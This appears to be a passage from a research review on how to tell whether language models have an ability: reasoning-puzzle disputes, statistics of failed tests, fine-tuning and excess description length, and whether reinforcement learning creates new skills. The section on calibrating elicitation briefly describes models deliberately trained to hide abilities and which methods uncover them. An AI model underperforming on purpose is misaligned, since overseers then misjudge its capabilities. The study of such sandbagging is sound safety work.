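Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat that holds three, six or more pairs cannot cross, yet the original study counted the models as failing these puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles but replied that their conclusion still held, because the models had already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves.

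*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro using only puzzles that have a solution. Gemini reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three. But Gemini also had little trouble when the boat held two, the capacity Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs. If another model from the same year could solve such puzzles, the earlier failures are poor evidence of a barrier that affects reasoning models in general.

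The Tower of Hanoi results held up better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, so that it never had to write a long answer. It still began to fail at around eight discs. When two copies of the model worked together, problems started at four discs. The copies rarely broke the rules but often moved the same discs back and forth without making progress. With ten attempts at each size, even failing all ten would have been compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

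#### Writing a program instead

Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves the 15-disc puzzle. The models did this with very high accuracy, although he ran too few trials to give a precise figure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are common in training data, so a model could write one without being able to follow the method. In their experiments, putting the method in the prompt hardly helped the models carry it out.

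Both results can be right, because they concern different abilities. The programs refute the claim that the models couldn't solve the Tower of Hanoi. They are irrelevant to the claim that the models couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure in writing, without tools, and the evidence for that claim is fairly good for these models. That evidence doesn't support the much broader conclusion about barriers to reasoning. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show at what puzzle size today's models would start to fail.

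### What makes a negative result informative

A useful report of failure includes the number of attempts and the prompts, tokens and tools the model was given. Without these details, the claim that a model can't solve a problem is hard to assess. If a reader knows that the model failed all 1,000 attempts, with three prompts, 64,000 tokens per attempt and no tools, they can calculate the highest success rate that remains plausible and decide whether someone with more resources might succeed.

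The tester should also try several methods that would fail for different reasons. Ten rewordings of a prompt add little evidence if the model fails because it loses its notes between moves. For the Tower of Hanoi, asking for a few moves at a time was useful because it ruled out the length of the answer as an explanation. The tester can also train the model further, which can reveal abilities that no prompt brings out.

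Still, a whole set of methods might miss an ability. To find out how likely this is, the tester can apply the same methods to a control, a model that is known to have the ability. Let s be the share of such models in which the methods reveal it. If a model without the ability never passes, then after a failure

odds that the model has the ability = earlier odds × (1 − s).

If the model initially has a 50% chance of having the ability, and the methods work on 30% of the controls, a failure lowers that probability only to 41%. If the methods work on 95% of the controls, a failure lowers it to about 5%. These figures assume that the controls resemble the model being tested, which is hard to arrange when a model may be hiding an ability in an unfamiliar way.

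Even one control can expose a faulty test. The small transformer that multiplies perfectly with its digits reversed would fail a test that used the ordinary order, and the tester would know that the format was at fault. An ordinary computer program that solves River Crossing would have failed at six pairs with a boat for three, which would have shown Apple's researchers that this version of the puzzle was impossible. Human players are a weaker control for ARC-AGI-3, because they show that the games have solutions but not that the software gives a model a fair chance.

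Finally, the tester should say in advance what the model will fail to do and what result would prove this wrong. Otherwise the tester can easily add harder puzzles until the model fails, or redefine the ability after it succeeds. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even in games it could solve. The foundation had already measured how many actions people took, so it could tell in September 2026 that this expectation was wrong. With the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

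## Fine-tuning as a test of whether an ability is present

When no prompt brings out an ability, a tester can train the model on examples of the task and see how quickly it improves. If a handful of examples is enough, the model probably had the ability already, because so few examples could hardly have taught it. If the model needs much more training, the training probably taught it the ability.

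### Why accuracy is not enough

Two models could both score 25% on a test with four choices per question, the same as guessing, and both score 93% after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Their scores could match even if one model had already learned the subject and needed only to learn to answer with a letter, while the other learned the subject from the examples.

Tracking accuracy during training helps, but it can miss most of the learning because accuracy changes only when the model's first choice changes. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 5% to 45% while a wrong answer stays at 50%. The model still gets the question wrong, although its loss has fallen from 4.3 bits to 1.2.

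### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues instead measure how much useful information a model takes from its training examples. They call the measure excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, L is the final model's average loss on new test questions, and the sum runs over all n training examples.

They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time, using a code based on the model's current predictions, and after each answer they both train their copies on it in the same way. The length of the whole message is the sum of the ℓᵢ. With the final model, Alice could send answers to n new questions of the same kind in about n × L bits. The difference between these two lengths is the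 EDL, the information that has moved from the message into the model's weights. Only the first pass through the examples counts towards the message, but further passes can raise the EDL by lowering L.

Suppose a model starts by guessing on a four-choice test, with a loss of 2 bits, and fine-tuning lowers the loss to 0.1 bits. If the loss drops to 0.1 after one example, that example contributes 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 bits and the rest contribute nothing. If the loss instead falls evenly over 1,000 examples, each example contributes about half of 1.9 bits on average, for a total of about 950 bits. The final models are equally good, but the second absorbed 500 times as much information as the first.

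One worked example can be enough if the model already has the ability and only has to find out what the tester wants. A reasonable reply to "What is 2 + 2?" might be "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". The example shows which kind of reply is right, and the model can then apply its ability to every later question.

The table shows the same two cases if the tester had stopped after different numbers of examples. In the gradual case, the loss stays at 0.1 after the first 1,000 examples.

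| Training examples | Sudden drop: total bits | Sudden drop: bits per example | Gradual fall: total bits | Gradual fall: bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 0.019 | 9.6 | 0.096 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 0.0019 | 951 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 0.00019 | 951 | 0.095 |

A small total does not by itself show that an ability was latent. After ten examples, the gradual learner has the smaller total because it has learned almost nothing. The tester also has to check how far the test loss fell. It fell by 1.9 bits in the sudden case and only about 0.02 bits in the gradual one.

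A second clue is whether the figure per example falls from the start, as it does when training elicits an ability, or rises at first, as it does when training teaches one. Donoway and colleagues derive a similar rise and fall for a task made up of many separate concepts, each of which the model must see at least once. In their calculation, the figure peaks when there are about 1.8 times as many examples as concepts.

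### Random labels, format and rare questions

Donoway and colleagues use several toy cases to show what the EDL measures. In one, the right answers to four-choice questions are random. The model has a loss of 2 bits on each new training example, and the final model has the same loss on the test, so the EDL is zero. This is true even if the model memorises all the training answers on later passes, because memorising them doesn't help with new questions. If memorising makes the model overconfident, its test loss can rise above 2 bits, which makes the EDL negative.

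Format can distort the result in the other direction. Suppose every example uses the wording "The answer is B" and a model that knows the subject at first loses 10 bits on the unexpected words. If it learns the wording over 20 examples, this adds about 100 bits to the total, compared with 1.9 bits for the ability itself. A model that doesn't know the subject learns the wording just as fast, which can look like the start of elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

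The third case is a rule that applies to only some of the questions. If the rule lowers the loss by 1.9 bits on 1% of them, the average loss falls by 0.019 bits. A model could learn something entirely new and still have a low EDL, much as a rare skill barely changes the loss in pretraining. A tester interested in that rule should train and test on questions that need it.

### Evidence that elicitation takes less information

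*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applied EDL to real language models. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. The paper reports that eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level of performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example recovered a large part of a model's best performance.

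This could be circular. If researchers call an ability latent because it took few bits to bring out, they haven't discovered that latent abilities take few bits. Donoway and colleagues avoid this problem in one experiment by controlling what the model knew. They report that first teaching a model to multiply, using ordinary operator notation, turned a later task from teaching into elicitation and cut the information needed for it by a factor of about 10 to 100. They knew this model had the relevant skill because they had taught it. As a control, they also shuffled the answers in the training data, and the EDL fell to nearly zero.

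The tests used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and a model trained on simple children's stories. The multiplication result is good evidence that EDL responds to prior knowledge. EDL is harder to check on an ability that a model may have picked up from trillions of tokens of ordinary text, because no one has a record of whether it did.

### How few parameters need to change

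Another approach limits how many of the model's parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) froze all but a few randomly chosen parameters and measured how far training those few closed the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. For example, if a model scores 20% before fine-tuning and 80% after full fine-tuning, a score of 50% closes half the gap.

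Training only 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Across several task types and model sizes, recovery followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters grew.

Training only 100 parameters can't add a complex skill to a model, because they can't hold enough information. *How much can language models memorize?* estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters hold 360 bits, or 45 bytes, about as much as a short sentence. This estimate is an average for whole models and may not apply to a few parameters trained alone. But even at a full 32 bits each, they would hold only 400 bytes, so the rest of the skill must already have been in the frozen weights.

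However, the number of parameters may separate elicitation from teaching less sharply than the number of bits does. Donoway and colleagues found that training a small set of parameters starts to do worse than full fine-tuning once the EDL per parameter passes a threshold, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. At those rates, the ability that took 1.9 bits would need about 19 to 190 parameters, and the one that took 950 bits would need at most about 950. The 500-fold difference in bits would shrink to at most a 50-fold difference in parameters.

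The number of parameters that must be trained also depends on the training method. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rewards for correct answers, which raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91%. Training the same number of parameters to imitate worked solutions raised the score to only 83%, and imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match the reward-based result. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation uses capacity on details of the solutions that don't affect whether the answer is right. A tester who used only imitation might have concluded that the model needed much more teaching to gain the ability.

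In the same study, Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, the 13 parameters may have partly brought out familiarity with this kind of problem rather than a more general ability to reason.

A small update can still take a lot of computation to find. Morris and colleagues went through 7,500 problems three times and sampled four answers to each problem on each pass, or 90,000 answers in total. The finished update fits in 26 bytes, but finding it from scratch requires the problems, a way to check the answers and the computing power.

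### Calibrating the test on known abilities

Researchers can test an elicitation method on a model that they know has a hidden ability. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, did this with models they had trained to hide abilities. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability, but steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the models most resistant to elicitation. Combining methods also seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

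A tester who used only prompts would have got the right result on the multiple-choice questions but the wrong one on the programming task, so calibration on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

The simpler calculation for failed tests assumes that a model without the ability never passes, but enough fine-tuning will teach it to one. The tester therefore also needs controls that lack the ability, such as models whose training text left out the subject. If f is the share of these that pass, and s is still the share of models with the ability that pass, then

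odds after a pass = earlier odds × s / f

odds after a failure = earlier odds × (1 − s) / (1 − f).

The table uses invented values and starts from a 50% chance that the model has the ability.

| | s | f | Chance of ability after a pass | Chance of ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | 80% | 2% | 98% | 17% |
| Heavy fine-tuning | 99% | 60% | 62% | 2% |

Passing a test after light fine-tuning is strong evidence that the model already had the ability. The evidence is weak after heavy fine-tuning, which may have taught the ability. Failure, however, is most informative after heavy fine-tuning. A tester can therefore start with a few examples and add more only if the model fails.

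Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, used an extreme control of the second kind, a network with random weights. They tried a range of prompts and training methods on pretrained and random versions of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model. The best GSM8K score was 67.6% for the pretrained version and 1.1% for the random one. The methods could not have supplied the ability alone, so most of what the pretrained model needed must have come from pretraining. This doesn't show that the pretrained model could already solve the problems, since it may have had only part of the ability.

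### When fine-tuning gives a misleading answer

Fine-tuning can fail to bring out an ability because the training data are poor. In the extreme case, if the answers are random, the EDL is zero whatever the model could already do. Less obvious faults include wrong answers, ambiguous questions and examples that are too narrow. To check the data, the tester can use them to fine-tune a model known to have the ability but which doesn't show it. If that model still doesn't show the ability, the problem is probably in the data or the training.

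The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, may also fail to reach a good solution. If its steps are too small, the loss may hardly move, so the model looks incapable, or it may fall slowly, so the EDL is too high. In the four-choice case, if the loss took 100 examples to fall when one could have been enough, the EDL would be about 96 bits instead of 1.9. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL depends on the training method, and advise keeping the method fixed when comparing models or tasks.

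Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, show that the effect of the optimiser can differ between models. They compared two ways of using rewards to set the same few parameters, one that follows gradients and one that searches by trying out values. With two parameters, searching scored 4.9 percentage points higher than following gradients on GSM8K for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, but no higher for Llama 3.1 8B. A tester who used only the gradient method would have underestimated how much tuning those two parameters could improve Qwen's score.

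Stopping fine-tuning at the wrong time can also hide an ability. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked models that match images with text. Fine-tuning them on category names alone raised one score on held-out material from about 13.9 to a peak between 15.6 and 17.7, but the gain was temporary. Someone who tested only the final model could have missed it. Saving copies of the model throughout training avoids this but requires more testing.

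Fine-tuning is harder to use as a test when no one can do the task well, because people can't write good answers to train the model on. A model trained on their weaker answers may learn to reproduce the mistakes. If people get 60% of the answers right, a model that could get 90% would lower its training loss by imitating their errors, provided the errors were predictable. The tester would then see a score near 60% and might mistake it for the model's limit.

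Training with rewards needs only a way to check answers, so it can sometimes be used where demonstrations are missing. EDL doesn't yet cover this case, because Donoway and colleagues analyse only training on given answers.

### Latent and taught as a matter of degree

A model that learns an ability through fine-tuning may already have had part of it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters on 800 medical terms and their codes, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. Before fine-tuning, they sampled 50 answers from the model for each term and counted it as having latent knowledge of the code if at least one answer was right.

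The model learned these half-known codes after an average of 2.9 passes through the training data, compared with 11.4 for the others. The more often it had sampled the right code, the faster it learned that code. Codes that had appeared in at least 10% of the samples took 1.0 pass on average, and the rest of the half-known codes took 3.4.

Some of the codes in the "unknown" group were probably latent too. If a model has a 1% chance of giving the right code in each sample, 50 samples will miss it about 61% of the time. The boundary between the groups therefore depends partly on how many samples the researchers drew. By the end of training, the model had learned 98.4% of the half-known codes and 69.7% of the unknown ones, so it could also learn many codes it had shown no sign of knowing.

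Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also used a second set of terms, from a catalogue of gene functions, and left half of them out of the training data. After training, the model gave the right code for 5.8% of the 379 left-out terms it had previously got wrong. The training data did not contain these codes, so these corrections are a more direct sign of elicitation than learning speed is. They were more common for terms with latent knowledge. But the experiments used one model and largely arbitrary facts, so results may differ for skills such as programming.

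Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how hard it is to adapt a model by the length of the shortest program that, given the model's weights, reaches a chosen score. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a set of changes to the weights. On GSM8K, a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model to 72.2%. The smaller SmolLM3 reached its best score only with a program of around 6.2 gigabytes. They too found no principled length below which an adaptation counts as superficial, so they report the whole trade-off between length and score.

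No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so each of these lengths is only an upper limit. A short program proves that an ability was easy to obtain, but a long one doesn't prove that it was hard, because a shorter one may exist. The number of examples or parameters a tester needed is also only an upper limit, since another attempt might need fewer.

How hard it is to reach a dangerous level of performance may matter more for safety decisions than whether the ability counts as latent. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest comparing the length of the shortest program for a dangerous task with and without access to a model's weights. If the weights hardly shorten the program, releasing them should not make the task much easier. The researchers can estimate an upper limit on the length with the weights, but the length without any pretrained model is much harder to estimate, so they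 could not measure the difference directly.

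## Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers, so it might teach a model abilities that nothing in its training text demonstrates. Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because they define "can solve" differently.

### From imitating text to succeeding

In reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training raises the average reward, which for one problem is

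J = Σ π(y) r(y),

where π(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y, r(y) is the reward, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The reward ignores how closely an answer resembles human text.

Suppose that only one answer, y*, is correct. Fine-tuning on y* moves the weights in the direction ∇ log π(y*), the one that raises its log probability fastest. Under reinforcement learning J equals π(y*), so the average step is

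∇J = π(y*) ∇ log π(y*).

On average, reinforcement learning updates the model in the same direction as fine-tuning on the answer, but the size of the update is multiplied by the model's own chance of producing that answer. If that chance is one in a million, the average update is a million times smaller than with fine-tuning.

In practice, the model samples a small group of answers to each problem. GRPO, a widely used method, scores each answer against its group:

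advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is about +2.65 and each wrong answer's is about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). For a problem that the model solves 0.1% of the time, this happens in about 99% of groups of eight.

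A model may get better at a problem it has never solved, because training on other problems changes its weights. Much of the dispute is about whether this happens in practice.

### Base models catch up with more attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six sets of problems ranging from school exercises to competitions. They drew up to 128 answers per problem on some sets and up to 1,024 on others. They also tested two models on programming and one on mathematics problems with pictures.

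The trained models did better when each model gave one answer per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when each gave tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each gave 128 answers per problem.

The table shows results from one training run of Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics. It gives the percentage of problems the model solved with one attempt at each, then the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

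| Training steps | Training problems, 1 answer | Training problems, 256 answers | New problems, 1 answer | New problems, 256 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training can raise a model's average success rate but lower its chance of solving some problems even once in many attempts. This can happen when training makes the model much better at some problems and worse at others. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it might solve one 90% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time, which raises its average success rate from 5% to about 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would have only a 23% chance of solving the second.

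Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of the same 20. Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' successes, at least on school problems. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest problems it solved in one set, and for 24 of the problems they found at least one answer with valid reasoning.

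They concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base model and are limited by it. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model beat its base model at every number of attempts. This fits the formulas above, because supplied solutions can teach a model something it would hardly ever write by itself.

The evidence that reinforcement learning made the models more efficient is strong, but the evidence for a fixed boundary on what they can solve is weaker. The base model already solved 96.2% of one 500-problem set within 256 attempts, so training could show an expansion on only about 19 problems. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning methods, and all six scored slightly above 96.2% after 150 steps. They also measured how likely the base model was to generate the trained model's solutions, but for only two problems.

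Later results vary more between models. When Cai and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to Qwen3-8B, the share of AIME 2025 problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 12.2% to 36.7%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share fell from 20% to 10%. The test has only 30 problems, but these results suggest that the effect depends on the starting model.

### Making each step more reliable

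A model may be fairly good at every step of a long problem and still almost never finish it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting them all right is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%.

If training raises the accuracy of each step to 70%, the chance becomes

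0.7⁵ ≈ 17%,

about 69 times as high.

To test this, they invented four systems of rules. In one, each item is three letters, and combining two items means adding the letters as numbers from A = 0 to Z = 25, starting again at A after Z. For example, combining ACZ with BBC gives BDB. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by reinforcement learning on 12,800 problems with a single operation, then tested them on 800 problems that required chaining two to five operations.

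The original models failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. In the trained models, the product of the accuracies on the separate steps closely tracked the accuracy on whole problems, as the explanation predicts. The Llama and Gemma models also got worse at some single operations they had previously done well.

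Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability because they consider a capability absent when exhaustive sampling finds no solution. But 128 attempts are not exhaustive. A model with a success rate of 0.24% has about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and a 91% chance in 1,000. The models may therefore have already been able to solve some of the problems classed as impossible, though rarely. The training clearly enabled the models to solve long problems they could not reliably solve before, even though it never rewarded a long solution.

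### Agents that search for information

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that the result for mathematics would not hold for agents that use tools. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, an agent has to look up who directed the film and then search for that person. Many attempts with one search each can't replace one attempt with two searches, unless the model already knows part of the answer. The researchers therefore varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each attempt.

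They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning and another by imitating expert searches, using the same 200 questions for both. The table shows how many of 100 test questions of each type the models solved at least once in 64 attempts. The models could search up to five times per attempt, except on the mathematics questions, where they had no search tool.

| Questions | Original model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
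|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the last type, the original model scored slightly higher with one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%) but fell behind as the number of attempts grew, which is the opposite of the pattern in mathematics.

The difference between 77 and 81 is small. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved five questions that the original model missed, and missed one that the original solved. If a coin toss had decided each of those six questions, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The comparison with the model trained by imitation is more convincing. The reinforcement learning model solved nine questions that the imitation model missed, and missed one that the imitation model solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by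 chance only about 2% of the time.

*KARL* (2026) describes a similar gain in agents that search documents. After a round of reinforcement learning, the agent solved some training questions that the starting model had failed on all 16 attempts. The researchers call this direct evidence of expanding capabilities. However, 16 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 17%, so the starting model may already have been able to solve some of those questions.

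### Getting the first success

A pass-or-fail reward can't show a model how to improve on a problem it never solves, but a more informative reward might. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe*, using puzzles in a programming language they had invented. In one family of puzzles, the model has to write a program that accepts a coloured tape only if the tape contains a certain pattern. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

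Ordinary pass-or-fail training made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Performance improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs. They then switched back to pass-or-fail rewards and continued training the same model. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly. The final model solved nearly all the puzzles.

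This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce an ability that the starting model did not usefully have. The starting model had failed 12,800 times, so its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%. No one showed it a solution, though the partial credit did indicate which failed programs were nearly right. In another set of tasks, on simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and some new combinations of familiar features, but did badly when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

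Cai and colleagues instead gave the model a few solutions. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models and three mathematics tests, this raised the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

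The original models left 538 problems unsolved, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. The models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the original models had solved. This shows that training which includes reinforcement learning can change which problems a model can solve, but not that reinforcement learning can do this alone, because the teacher's solutions brought in outside information.

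Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that we can't say whether reinforcement learning creates abilities until we specify what the starting model can do. In Qu's experiment, one operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying them in turn to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Qu fine-tuned three small models until they could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined two to four operations, even with 64 attempts at each.

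Reinforcement learning on combined problems then did not improve the two Qwen models, but it raised the Gemma model's success rate to 47.6%. Qu found in the records that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before training started. The tests had missed these rare successes, but training could apparently build on them. Given just 100 worked examples of combined operations, one of the Qwen models started from a success rate of 6.4%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 45.2%.

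Qu also found that a model can fail a direct test of a skill but still use it in a longer task. Some models that had seen the second operation only in combinations failed almost every question about that operation alone, yet used it correctly in some complete solutions. A tester who checked only the separate skills would have concluded that these models lacked a skill they needed for the longer task.

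### A few choices within each answer

Researchers can also test what reinforcement learning adds by transferring parts of its effect to the base model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, did this with Qwen3-4B and 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model generate text as usual, but wherever its top choice for the next token differed from the trained model's, they inserted the trained model's choice.

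They had to intervene at only about 4% of tokens, and accuracy rose to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so each still contained roughly 250 borrowed choices, and each choice could change everything the base model wrote afterwards.

The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with this word recovered 35% of the gain by itself. The later choices contributed more, and simple rules did not reproduce them:

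- Using the base model's own top choice wherever the two models disagreed, after the same opening, gave 14.7%, compared with 13.2% for the opening alone.
- Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at set points, in imitation of the trained model's habit of checking its work, cut accuracy to 4.5%.
- A sampling method that favours answers the base model already considers likely gave no consistent improvement on AIME.

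The last result suggests that reinforcement learning makes a model give its most likely answers more often and also changes which choices the model is most likely to make.

In a separate run with many more samples, the researchers compared the combined system with both models.

| | Solved with 1 answer | Solved within 256 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 61.4% |
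| Base model with borrowed choices | 19.0% | 67.5% |

The first two rows reproduce the pattern that Yue and colleagues found. The third shows that the trained model's score at 256 attempts understates the value of the choices it had learned, perhaps because it had also lost variety. The combined system's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish that training created reasoning the base model could never produce.

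### What "can solve" means

Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. Training expands this boundary if the new model can solve a problem that the old one would not solve in any number of attempts.

Taken literally, this makes every model capable of everything, since almost no string of tokens has a probability of exactly zero. Suppose a correct solution has 100 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of one in a million. The whole solution then has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, which is still above zero, so it would eventually appear with unlimited attempts. Even a network with random weights would solve every problem that has a written answer, so training could not expand the boundary of what it can solve.

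Some sampling methods exclude the least likely tokens, which gives some solutions a probability of exactly zero. But then the boundary between what the model can and cannot do depends on the sampling settings, and changing them would move it without changing the model.

Zhai and colleagues measured success within 64 attempts, so their data are unaffected, but their explanation conflicts with their definition. They conclude that reinforcement learning expanded the boundary by reweighting strategies the original model already had, yet reweighting leaves a probability of zero at zero. Yue and colleagues avoid the problem by noting that even random tokens would succeed with an astronomically large number of attempts, and by basing their case on numbers of attempts that are practical to run.

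Li and Liu repair the definition by counting only what a model can produce within a finite budget, which they call its accessible support. Training elicits an ability if it makes behaviour within this range more reliable, and creates one if it brings new behaviour into the range. Li and Liu also distinguish solutions that are merely rare from those behind a "barrier", which a model can reach only through a series of unlikely intermediate steps. Rewards for partial progress, search, tools or new information can help the model get past a barrier. On this view, the partial credit in the programming puzzles plausibly created an ability.

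Whether reinforcement learning seems to have added an ability then depends on how many attempts the model gets. The next table applies the usual formula for repeated attempts to the five-step problem, which the model solves 0.24% of the time before training and 17% afterwards.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of a success before training | Chance of a success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 17% |
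| 8 | 1.9% | 77% |
| 128 | 27% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 91% | almost 100% |

From the same facts in the table, someone who allows eight attempts would say that training created the ability, while someone who allows 1,000 would say that the model already had it. As with repeated failures on a test, the right number of attempts depends on how people will use the model.

The budget must also exclude the training under study. Li and Liu include optimisation among the resources that determine what is within reach. If that covers the reinforcement learning run, then everything the run achieved was within reach from the start, and training could never create an ability. A fair comparison might give the base model as many attempts as the training run used. For the programming puzzles, training at the study's default settings sampled roughly 350,000 programs in the 450 steps before the sudden improvement,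 far more than the 12,800 used to test the original model.

### What a changed objective can add

Reinforcement learning has produced models that reliably solve problems their starting models almost never solved. Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability requires reliable success, so some of these abilities count as new under it, unless a better prompt would have brought them out before training. We therefore can't conclude that a chatbot lacks an ability because text prediction never rewarded it if a later stage of training did.

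A model can also fail to learn an ability that the reward favours. The pass-or-fail reward favoured solving the programming puzzles, but the model learned nothing from it until training with partial credit had made complete solutions achievable. The small transformers that failed to find paths through star-shaped maps had a similar problem, since nothing rewarded them for learning part of the method. To predict what reinforcement learning will add, a developer needs to know how often the model already succeeds on the training problems and whether the reward gives credit for partial progress.

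*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) finds that separate training runs tend to improve performance on the same individual problems. Measures of how close the base model already was to solving a problem accounted for less than half of this predictable improvement. The results of models that had already been through such training predicted it better.

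## Mathematical proofs of what cannot be learned

Experiments can show that particular training runs failed to produce an ability, while a proof can rule out the ability for every run of a certain kind. But the proof holds only under its assumptions, which often differ from the conditions in which people use language models.

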